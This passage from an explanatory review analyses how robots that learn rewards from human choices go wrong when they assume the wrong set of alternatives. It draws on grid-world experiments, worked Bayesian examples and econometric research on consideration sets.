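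The table gives a small example of each class. The options are routes that cross 0, 1 or 2 units of lava. The person dislikes lava and always takes the route with the least lava. The robot starts with even odds on whether the person likes or dislikes lava, and β is 1.

| Assumed set compared with the actual set | Could the person choose the best option? | Actual routes | Assumed routes | Posterior for "dislikes lava" with the actual set | With the assumed set |
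|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Larger | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Overlapping | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Larger | No | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Overlapping | No | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The bottom row reproduces the one-feature reversal described earlier.

The five classes exclude every case in which the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the robot would then immediately know that its set was wrong. This rules out cases in which the best option is in the actual set but missing from the assumed one, since the simulated person always picks the best option they have.

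Both exclusions are less reliable outside the simulations. A real person might overlook the best option or slip, and choose something the robot expected, so the robot wouldn't discover that its set was incomplete. A robot also may not treat an unexpected act as a warning. Jonnavittula and Losey's learner adds the act to the assumed set.

A robot also can't tell which class its error belongs to, because that depends on what the person wants. For example, the guest who didn't know the phrase "stay where you are" said "not into the water". A robot that assumed the guest knew both phrases became too sure that the guest wanted it to reach the goal. If the guest did want that, "not into the water" was the best phrase, and the error only made the robot surer of something true. But if the guest wanted the robot to keep still, the best phrase was the one the guest didn't know, and the same error made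 the robot surer that the guest wanted it to reach the goal when they didn't.

### The grid worlds

Freedman and colleagues ran their main experiment in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 moves, in any of eight directions, to reach a goal in the bottom right. Each square has an amount of lava between 0 and 1. The robot is given the goal's value, which is 2, and has to learn one weight for lava and another for each time step. The person wants a short path with little lava, so both true weights are negative.

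For each grid, the researchers collected every path that is optimal under at least one reward function. They randomly drew six pairs of actual and assumed sets per class from these paths, which makes 24 cases per class across all grids. The simulated person demonstrates the best path in their actual set, and the robot learns from it with the Boltzmann formula, once using the actual set and once using the assumed set. Each time, the robot averages the possible reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and follows the best path under that average.

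Regret is the true reward of the path the robot follows after learning with the actual set, minus that of the path it follows after learning with the assumed set. A regret of zero means only that the two paths earn the same true reward. Both could be poor, particularly if the person had nothing good to demonstrate. Regret can be negative if the assumed set happens to make the robot more confident in the true reward. Jonnavittula and Losey instead measured regret against the best possible path, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

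The paper doesn't state which β the robot used, and a different value could have made the regrets for the same pairs of sets larger or smaller.

### How much reward the robot lost

The median regret was zero in all five classes. Freedman and colleagues take this to mean that the wrong set often didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its plan. The guest's robot, for instance, would go round the water whichever set it assumed. The averages differ much more:

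| Assumed set compared with the actual set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Overlapping | No | 2.059 | 6.38 | 24.7 |

The largest regret, 24.7, is more than 12 times the robot's reward for reaching the goal. It came from a case in which the sets overlapped and the person lacked the best option, and it accounts for half of the total regret in that class. The standard deviation implies that at least one other case in the class had a regret above 11. A few cases with large regrets therefore account for most of the average of 2.059.

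With only 24 cases per class, the averages are uncertain. The standard error is about 1.3 for the mean of 2.059 and 0.13 for the mean of 0.228, so a standard test wouldn't clearly distinguish either from zero. The study gives better evidence that very bad cases can occur than of how often they occur or how bad they are on average.

Freedman and colleagues also measured the robot's confidence with each set, using the entropy of its posterior. When the person could choose the best option, an assumed set that was too small made the robot overconfident, with entropy 0.256 lower on average than with the actual set. A set that was too large made it underconfident by the same amount. But a larger set doesn't always lower confidence. It makes the robot more confident in the one-feature table above and in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations.

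### How a choice comes to mean its opposite

As in the one-feature reversal, the most dangerous case is when the person's choice has the lowest true reward in the assumed set. If the set has n options, the Boltzmann formula gives that choice a probability of at most 1/n under the true reward. Reversing the sign of every weight makes the same choice the best in the set, with a probability of at least 1/n. The reversed weights therefore explain the choice at least as well as the true weights do, for any positive β.

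The person's choice can't be the worst option in the assumed set if the best option was open to them, because they chose it and the assumed set contains nothing better. If the assumed set contains all the person's real options plus others, it includes whatever they rejected, so their choice is normally better than at least one option in it. If the two sets only partly overlap, the assumed set can leave out everything the person rejected and add only options that are better than their choice.

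Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has two poor paths to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. In a simplified version, the chosen path has 2 units of lava and 3 of length, and the rejected path has 3 units of each. Each feature has a weight of +1 if the person likes it or −1 if they dislike it. The robot starts by treating both as equally likely, and β is 1.

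| Alternatives that the robot compares with the person's path | Posterior for "dislikes lava" | Posterior for "dislikes long paths" |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected path (the actual set) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| The rejected path, and a shorter one with as much lava as the person's | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A shorter path with as much lava, and one of the same length with less lava | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the robot still has evidence that the person avoids lava, but it assumes they turned down a shorter path and infers that they like long ones. In the third row, it lacks the only comparison in which the person avoided lava, and it gets both features wrong. Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in their example. With the larger set, the most probable reward penalised lava but favoured long paths, and with the overlapping set it favoured both. A robot that optimises this last reward has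 good reason to stay in the lava until its moves run out, which would explain a very large regret.

Freedman and colleagues write that only overlapping sets allow this worst case, but their argument requires the person to have had at least two options. The peanut shopper had only one, the flashy pack. The robot's set includes that pack and others, and the flashy pack can be the worst of them because the shopper never rejected anything worse.

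A robot can also draw the opposite conclusion when the person's choice isn't the worst in the assumed set. This happened with the joystick user, whose 75% spill was only the second worst of the five assumed paths. That robot also assumed a larger set than the user had, and the user lacked the best option. The mean regret for this class was only 0.228 in the grid worlds, but those sets were drawn at random. A robot that assumes people can demonstrate anything it can execute will much more systematically add good options that they lack.

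### When the errors cancel

The means of 0.04 and −0.04 add up to zero, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Let X and Y be two choice sets, and let R(Y, c) be the true reward the robot earns if it sees the choice c, assumes the set Y, and acts on what it learns. If X is the actual set and c_X is the person's choice from it, the regret from assuming Y is

Regret(X, Y) = R(X, c_X) − R(Y, c_X)

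Now swap the sets, so that the person chooses from Y and the robot assumes X:

Regret(Y, X) = R(Y, c_Y) − R(X, c_Y)

If the person would make the same choice from either set, c_X and c_Y are the same option, and the regret from assuming X when Y is right is the negative of the regret from assuming Y when X is right. The average regret is therefore zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version.

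The proof is correct, but its conditions are demanding. A person who always picks the best option will make the same choice from both sets only if both contain the best option overall. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two classes in which the person lacked that option. For example, suppose the actual routes cross 1 or 2 units of lava and the robot assumes 0, 1 or 2. If the two sets are swapped, the person would take the route with no lava, which the robot thinks is impossible. The study excludes such cases, so no gains offset the losses in these two classes.

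People who make mistakes also break this condition. A person who sometimes picks the second-best option will pick it with different probabilities from different sets, because the other options in each set also have some chance of being picked. The losses and gains then no longer match exactly, even if both sets contain the best option.

The theorem also assumes that robots are equally likely to make each error and its reverse. Real robots don't meet this condition, because the choice set in standard inverse reinforcement learning is usually too large and seldom too small. To predict how such a robot will perform, a designer needs the average for sets that are too large, which the theorem doesn't provide.

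Even when all the conditions hold, an average of zero can include real harm to some owners, because gains by robots in other homes don't help the owner of a robot that does worse. In a quarter of the cases where the assumed set was too small, the robot lost at least 0.17 compared with learning from the actual set. (The paper prints the upper and lower quartiles the wrong way round.)

The matching figures are weaker support for the theorem than they appear. Two independent samples of 24 random cases would almost never have exactly opposite means and quartiles, and the same standard deviation, to four decimal places. The cases with larger sets are probably the cases with smaller sets with the two sets swapped, in which case the figures had to match. The overlapping sets that shared the best option are a better test, because a swapped pair belongs to the same class. Their mean regret was −0.001,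 very close to the predicted zero.

Freedman and colleagues note that the proof also applies to confidence. These overlapping sets should therefore make robots overconfident and underconfident equally often, but the paper reports a tendency towards overconfidence. This may be due to chance, or the assumed sets in that sample may have tended to be smaller than the actual ones.

If people chose exactly as the robot's Boltzmann formula predicts, and their rewards varied exactly as its prior assumes, a wrong choice set couldn't raise the robot's average reward, because a robot that knew the actual set would already make the best use of each choice. The average of −0.04 for larger sets might suggest that a wrong set helps, but here the simulated person never made mistakes while the robot allowed for them, and the researchers used the true reward to sort the cases into classes. In the one-feature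 table, for instance, the larger set raises the probability of the truth from 0.73 to 0.88, closer to the certainty that a flawless person's choice would justify.

### People who only think of paths to the goal

In a fifth grid world, Freedman and colleagues replaced the random sets with sets based on a mistake that real people might make. The simulated person considers only demonstrations that end at the goal, because in ordinary language a goal is where a task ends. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so its set contains every path that is optimal under some reward function. This includes one path that the person's set lacks, which avoids the lava altogether and doesn't end at the goal.

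The person never considers the lava-free path and demonstrates a long path to the goal that crosses lava. The robot concludes that the person considered the lava-free path and rejected it.

Adding one path that the person couldn't take can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose each unit of lava has a penalty of 1, the goal is worth 2, and the person can reach it by crossing either 4 or 6 units of lava. If path length doesn't matter, these paths are worth −2 and −4, and the person takes the better one. The robot starts out treating penalties of 1 and 0 as equally likely, and β is 1. If it assumes the actual choice set, it gives the penalty of 1 a probability of 0.64. If it adds a path worth 0, which avoids both the lava and the goal, that probability falls to 0.20.

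In the grid world, the regret was 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal and about three times the average for random sets of the same class. The robot was also less confident than it should have been, with entropy 0.614 higher than with the actual set. This example uses one grid and one pair of sets, chosen to show the problem, and the researchers didn't test whether people ignore paths that end elsewhere. The example still shows that a designer can cause a large error without assuming that people have any special skill, because the person was physically able to demonstrate the lava-free path.

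### From grid worlds to real feedback

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets aren't a realistic model of people, and they plan to use human biases and more complex environments. People's real options are rarely a random selection. A person who can't keep a cup level can't take any of the paths that require it, and someone who hasn't noticed a laptop won't consider any route chosen to avoid it. Such gaps could make the worst cases more or less common than they were in the simulations.

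Each case also involves only one demonstration. The simulated person would give the same one every time, so more demonstrations would strengthen the robot's first inference, as they do with the peanuts. A robot that kept the same plan after one demonstration might change it after five, so the median of zero may not hold for robots that learn from people for longer.

Moves in the grid worlds always have the intended result, so the person can choose a whole path in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* points out that this isn't possible when chance affects outcomes, because people respond to each situation as it arises. It therefore models a demonstration as a series of choices between actions. An error in the set of available actions could recur at every step, which the experiments with whole paths don't test.

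The study covers only demonstrations. Freedman and colleagues chose them because the set of alternatives is large and the grounding is simple. They hoped to test other kinds of feedback later. A short search found no experiments that deliberately give a robot the wrong choice set for corrections, stops or language, although it barely covered language.

The closest later studies don't fill this gap. Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations also used only demonstrations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* mainly tested robots with a wrong rationality level, β, rather than a wrong choice set. Larian and colleagues took the choice sets for stops and corrections as given. Wang and Fitzgerald used real corrections but couldn't observe what each person valued.

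The earlier calculations for pushes, off switches and sentences show that a wrong choice set can reverse what a robot learns from one act. They don't show how often a robot would lose reward over a whole task, or how much. Researchers could measure both with Freedman and colleagues' design. For example, they could limit a simulated owner to pushes of 10 centimetres, have the robot assume a limit of 30, and compare its behaviour with that of a robot that knows the true limit.

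With real people, researchers would have to limit the choices themselves, because they can't otherwise know the actual choice set. A study of pushes could restrict how far the arm moves, and a study of language could give some participants a shorter list of commands. Ngui and colleagues suggest another restriction. A person can express a preference about how two objects, such as a cup and a laptop, are placed relative to each other only if they can move the objects and not just the arm. Researchers could let one group move only the arm and have the robot assume that group could have moved the objects too.

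## Assuming too many alternatives or too few

A designer who can't find out exactly what a person could have done still has to give the robot a set of alternatives. If that set is bound to be wrong, it helps to know whether to make it too large or too small. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, while Jonnavittula and Losey suggest erring towards a small one.

The two papers' findings about the robot's confidence also conflict. In Freedman and colleagues' grid worlds, robots that assumed too few alternatives became overconfident when the person could choose the best option, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that robots that assume too few alternatives are cautious.

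### The argument for each side

Freedman and colleagues got their worst results when the assumed set left out what the person had rejected and included better options that the person didn't have. A large enough set avoids this combination because it includes everything the person rejected. They hope that it will instead produce a milder error, in which the set is too large but the person did have the best option. In that case, the robot did slightly better on average than it did with the actual set.

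But assuming a larger set doesn't give the person any new options. If they lack the best option, as the joystick user did, assuming a large set causes the other kind of oversized-set error, which lowered reward on average in the grid worlds.

Jonnavittula and Losey argue from the worst case, in which a robot that assumes too many alternatives can become certain of a wrong reward, whereas one that assumes too few may learn nothing. Their proof takes β to infinity, but part of the argument holds for any positive β. If a person picks their best option, and the assumed set contains only things they could have done, their choice is also the best in that set. The choice then can't be evidence for the exact reverse of what the person wants, although it may still favour some other wrong reward. The worst reversals in the grid worlds happened when the choice was the worst in the assumed set.

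### Adding a single option

In the earlier one-feature example, with even odds and a β of 1, a learner that sees the person pick 1 over 0 gives "wanted" a probability of 0.73. The table shows how that probability changes if the learner assumes one more option.

| Option added to 0 and 1 | Posterior for "wanted" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.15 |

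Adding an option makes the person's choice less probable under both weights, and the posterior shifts away from the weight under which the probability falls by the larger proportion. Adding −1 lowers the probability of picking 1 from 0.73 to 0.67 if the person wants the feature, and from 0.27 to 0.09 if they don't. Adding 0.9 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.44 if they want the feature, because they would often settle for 0.9, and from 0.27 to 0.21 if they don't. For every positive β, an added option strengthens the evidence that the person wants the feature if it is below 0.5, halfway between the original options, and weakens that evidence if it is above 0.5.

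This can produce either finding about confidence. If the person could have picked −1 and the learner leaves it out, the learner is too cautious, with confidence of 0.73 instead of 0.88. If the person could have picked 0.9 and the learner leaves that out, it is overconfident, at 0.73 instead of 0.68. In both cases the learner misses one option and the person had the best option available, so the size of the set doesn't determine the effect.

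### Where the arguments part

Much of the disagreement comes from β. If β is infinite, the person is assumed to be perfectly rational, and an extra option can only rule rewards out. For example, such a person who wants the feature always picks 1 over 0.9, so adding 0.9 doesn't make the learner less confident. With a finite β, close substitutes take probability away from the person's choice. Freedman and colleagues' robot allowed for human mistakes, and its alternatives were all paths that are optimal under some reward. Close substitutes may therefore explain why larger sets made it less confident, although the paper doesn't test this.

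A finite β isn't the whole explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people who made mistakes, and the learner with the oversized set was still too confident. Their simulated people had handicaps, so the extra options probably included many that were better than anything the person could manage. Adding 4 in the table has this effect, making the learner wrongly 85% sure that the feature is unwanted, which is more confident than it was with the actual set. Adding 2 leaves it undecided. Options out of the person's reach can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on how good they are.

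The two studies agree more than they seem to. Both want the robot to consider worse options that the person passed over. Freedman and colleagues would include nearly every option, while Jonnavittula and Losey generate sloppier versions of what the person did. The studies disagree about whether to include better options that the person may not have had. Including them is usually fairly safe when the person is an expert with full control of the arm, but when the person is a beginner using a joystick, it teaches the robot to spill coffee.

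A designer should also consider what the robot will do when it is unsure. If it can ask for another demonstration, learning too little from the last one wastes some of the user's time. If the robot has to carry the cup immediately and gives equal probability to "upright" and "spill", it might do either.

### An alarm for impossible choices

Freedman and colleagues advise assuming a large set of alternatives, which conflicts with their suggestion that a robot should fall back on a safe default when it sees an "impossible" act. A robot that assumes people can do anything will never see an act it considers impossible. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot won't either, since it adds every demonstration to its set.

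The alarm also depends on people making mistakes, as in the earlier one-feature reversal. The person in that example has a 79% chance of picking the "impossible" −1 at least once in five choices if β is 1, but only a 3% chance if β is 5. A robot with a careful teacher may therefore act on the wrong inference for a long time.

Even when the alarm works, it shows only that the set is wrong. The robot still needs a way to find out what belongs in the set, and a default that is safe in its current situation.

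### Keeping several sets in play

Instead of committing to one set, a robot can give each possible set C a probability and average over them:

P(a | r) = Σ P(C) × P(a | r, C)

Crawford and colleagues call this method "integrating over" the sets of options a person might have had, and trace it to Manski's work in 1977. It assumes that what people want doesn't affect which options they have. It also needs a list of the possible sets, and with 20 options there are more than a million. Crawford and colleagues point out that the analyst can drop any set that lacks something the person has been observed to choose. That leaves 32,768 sets if the person's options don't change and they have already chosen five of the 20.

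Knowing why options are missing further reduces the number of possible sets. The five coffee paths can form 31 sets, but if users differ only in how little they can spill, just five are possible.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) applies a similar idea to skill, using a joint probability distribution over a person's β and their reward. A learner that instead assumed the wrong preferences often over- or underestimated the person's expertise. Joint inference did worse when its hypotheses didn't include the true values, and its performance declined further the further away those values were. A robot that averages over choice sets would probably have the same weakness if its list lacked the right set or one close to it.

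### "Did not want it" and "could not do it"

Averaging over sets stops the robot from jumping to a conclusion, but it may not lead to the right one. Suppose the person picks 0 three times. The robot gives even odds to two sets, one in which the person could only have had less of the feature (0 and −1) and one in which they could have had more (0 and +1). It also starts with even odds on whether they want the feature. After the three choices, its probabilities for the four combinations are:

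| | Could only have had less | Could have had more |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the feature | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Doesn't want it | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The robot has learned that the person either wanted more and couldn't have it, or could have had more and didn't want it. Both explanations give the person's choices the same probabilities, so no number of further choices of 0 will show which is right. Economists call this an identification problem.

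In this situation, the robot's conclusion about what people want comes from its assumptions about what they can do. If it starts 90% sure that the person could have had more, the probability it assigns to the person wanting the feature falls to 14% after three choices and approaches 10% as the choices continue. A robot that assumes every user can demonstrate anything is in effect 100% sure that the person could have had more.

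*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes two ways out: restricting how preferences and choice sets can vary, or collecting richer data. For example, after the three choices in the table, the robot might get one more piece of evidence:

| Further evidence | Posterior for "wants the feature" |
|---|---|
| The person picks 0 three more times | 0.50 |
| The person picks +1 on an occasion when the robot knows that 0 and +1 are both available | 0.73 |
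| The person says they couldn't have had more, and such answers are right 90% of the time | 0.86 |
| The person once picks −1 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the robot became surer that the person wants the feature even though they chose less of it. Picking −1 shows that the options were 0 and −1, so the person avoided the worse one in three choices out of four.

### Working out what shoppers noticed

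Economists have a lot of data in which people's options vary, and several ways to use it. But according to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, the most common approach is still to assume, often implicitly, that everyone chose from the full set of options or from some known part of it. The paper instead assumes only that each person had at least a certain number of options.

If there are five options and everyone considers at least two, a person who picks the best option they consider must pick one of their four favorites. In general, with n options and at least k considered, the choice is among the person's top n − k + 1. The analyst rules out any preferences that rank the choice lower, which often leaves a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

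In the coffee example, the 75% spill ranks fourth of five under "upright" and second under "spill". If the robot assumes the user had at least two options, both rewards remain possible. If it assumes at least three, it wrongly rules out "upright", because this user had only two. The method's assumption is much weaker than that of standard reward learning, but it still has to be true.

The paper applies this method to the deductibles (the amounts to be paid towards a claim) that households chose for car collision insurance. The choices of more than three in four households could be explained only by a restricted choice set. Once the model allowed for such sets, low levels of risk aversion could explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively neutral about risk. Some earlier studies had estimated levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high.

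The assumed set also made a large difference in a study of British chocolate purchases. Crawford and colleagues estimated how much a typical increase in advertising adds to the value buyers place on a bar. When they assumed that people considered the complete range, the estimate was 52.5 pence, nearly the average price of a bar (58 pence). When they counted only bars the person had bought in the past year, it was 25.9 pence. Advertising can make people notice a bar as well as like it more, and a model in which people already notice every bar counts the whole effect as liking. The lower figure isn't necessarily right, though, because nobody knows the buyers' true tastes.

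An analyst who builds the set of alternatives from a buyer's past purchases may need McFadden's correction. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) gives the conditions for leaving it out. The buyer's behaviour, the available options and the products' attributes must all stay the same, and the record must be long enough for each product's share of purchases to approximate the probability of choosing it. Including older purchases makes the record longer, but also makes it more likely that one of these things changed. A robot learning from a joystick user who is improving with practice would face the same trade-off.

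Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, also use repeated purchases to recover how choice sets and preferences vary together across people. Their method needs either a long record or relatively few possible sets, as when each set contains the next smaller one. The coffee users' sets have this structure. In breakfast cereal data, they found that ignoring differences in choice sets can bias the estimated preferences.

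How people respond when an option changes can also indicate which options they considered. Suppose customers of an electricity company compare its price with a rival's. If they always look at both, only the difference matters, so a £5 rise by their own company drives away as many customers as a £5 cut by the rival. If they look at the rival only when their own bill goes up, the rival's cut has no effect. Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use such asymmetries to estimate the probability that people considered each option. In a laboratory experiment, they recovered both preferences and these probabilities from the final choices alone. According to the version published in 2021, earlier methods had needed surveys, or restrictions on how a product's attributes affect attention or taste.

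A robot could try something similar by making its planned route ten seconds slower on some days and the alternative ten seconds faster on others. If the owner redirects the robot only when its plan is slower, they probably don't think about the alternative until the plan annoys them. But the robot would need many trips to detect the difference, and most owners would dislike them.

*Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano, 2023) tested models in which customers first narrow down the options and then choose. These models significantly outperformed standard ones on online platforms, where people usually look at only a few of the listings. Better predictions don't prove that a model has separated taste from attention, since different combinations of the two can predict the same sales.

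### When tastes decide which options people see

This becomes harder when people's tastes affect which options they have. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) study this problem in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. It arises, for example, when an online shop shows each customer the products it expects them to like. An analyst who knows exactly which options each person saw can still reach the wrong conclusion about people's preferences.

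Their example is a population in which a quarter are cat people and the rest are dog people. Cat people choose a cat three-quarters of the time and a dog otherwise, and dog people do the reverse. Nobody ever chooses a fish. But cat people usually see only cats and dogs, while dog people usually see fish as well:

| | Without fish | With fish |
|---|---|---|
| How often cat people see these options | 3/4 | 1/4 |
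| How often dog people see these options | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Share choosing a dog in the data | 1/2 | 7/10 |
| Share who would choose a dog if everyone saw these options | 5/8 | 5/8 |

The presence of a fish is just a sign that the customer is probably a dog person. An analyst who doesn't know which customers are dog people might wrongly conclude that the fish makes dogs more attractive.

Tomlinson and colleagues found evidence of the same problem in hotel bookings. Many users saw hotels that already matched their preferences and picked the cheapest, so the data exaggerated the importance of price compared with factors such as star ratings. A robot could easily create data with the same bias. Once it has learned that its owner worries about the laptop, it may offer only routes well away from it, and the owner will pick the shortest. A company that pools these choices with those of other owners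 could conclude that people care about speed and not about laptops.

One remedy is to weight each choice by one over the probability that this person would have seen those options. In the table, choices without fish count 4/3 times for cat people and four times for dog people, which brings the share for dogs back to 5/8. The analyst needs the information that determined who saw which set, and everyone must have had some chance of seeing each set. A company could record how its robot selects the routes it offers, but not how the owner's body or attention rules out options.

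Another remedy is to include facts about the person in the model of their preferences, which works if those facts capture how tastes differ. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) allows the distribution of choice sets to differ between types of people, but assumes that within a type this distribution doesn't depend on the remaining differences in taste. A robot might group its users in this way, for example by whether they have a tremor. A tremor can make fast, precise movements impossible and also make a person want the robot's arm to move slowly, so the robot shouldn't treat their ability and their wishes as unrelated.

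### Asking people, and showing them options

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its choice set with the person. Crawford and colleagues note that economists already do this in surveys by asking people which alternatives they considered. If people know what they could have done, their answers can distinguish the alternatives they didn't want from those they couldn't carry out. But a beginner may mistakenly believe that they could have kept the cup level with a little more care.

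It may be better to test the user's ability directly by asking them to keep the cup as level as they can. Their goal is then known, so the amount they spill is evidence about their limits. If they still spill 75%, the robot can remove the level paths from its set and reconsider the earlier demonstrations.

Asking about options the person overlooked is harder, because the question adds to the options they know about. A shopper who hears "Did you consider the cheaper peanuts?" now knows about them. The robot should use the answer to interpret the earlier purchase, and treat the next purchase as a choice from a larger set of options.

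The robot can also show the person two paths and ask which is better, so it doesn't have to guess the alternatives. Even this may not work if the person can turn both down. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference surveys* examines surveys in which people choose one of several hypothetical products or buy nothing. Respondents may compare these products with real ones the researchers left out, which can noticeably bias estimates of what the products are worth to them.

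For example, a robot offers to carry a cup along a certain path, and the owner says no. The robot starts out thinking the path is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to the owner, and β is 1. If it assumes that "no" is worth 0, it becomes 88% sure that the path is bad. But if the owner was going to carry the cup themselves, which is worth 3 to them, the robot should be only 58% sure. Requiring the owner to pick one of two paths avoids the problem, but then the robot can't find out that both are bad.

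### Telling the person what the robot is unsure about

It can also be unclear whether a person was paying attention to something they could have done. In the method by Merker and colleagues, described earlier, a person who doesn't care about a feature (a weight of zero) behaves the same way as one who wasn't attending to it (a β of zero). Once the robot has named the feature and asked for new demonstrations, it can interpret them with a higher β for that feature.

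Twelve people tested this by guiding a real robot arm as it carried a mug. The researchers had told them all four aims: keep the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Before requesting new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the learned reward, on a scale set by the best and worst available trajectories. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it performed the task (p < .001 for both comparisons).

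The demonstrations themselves may not have been much better. Only the robot that named a feature then used a different β for the features it had asked about. Without this adjustment, its score fell by 0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the robot's model of what people were attending to.

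The explanation gave the robot a reason to rely on that model. Most participants who heard it reported concentrating on the feature it named, while those who watched the robot perform often misidentified the problem. But the robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show what happens when it names the wrong one. The explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.
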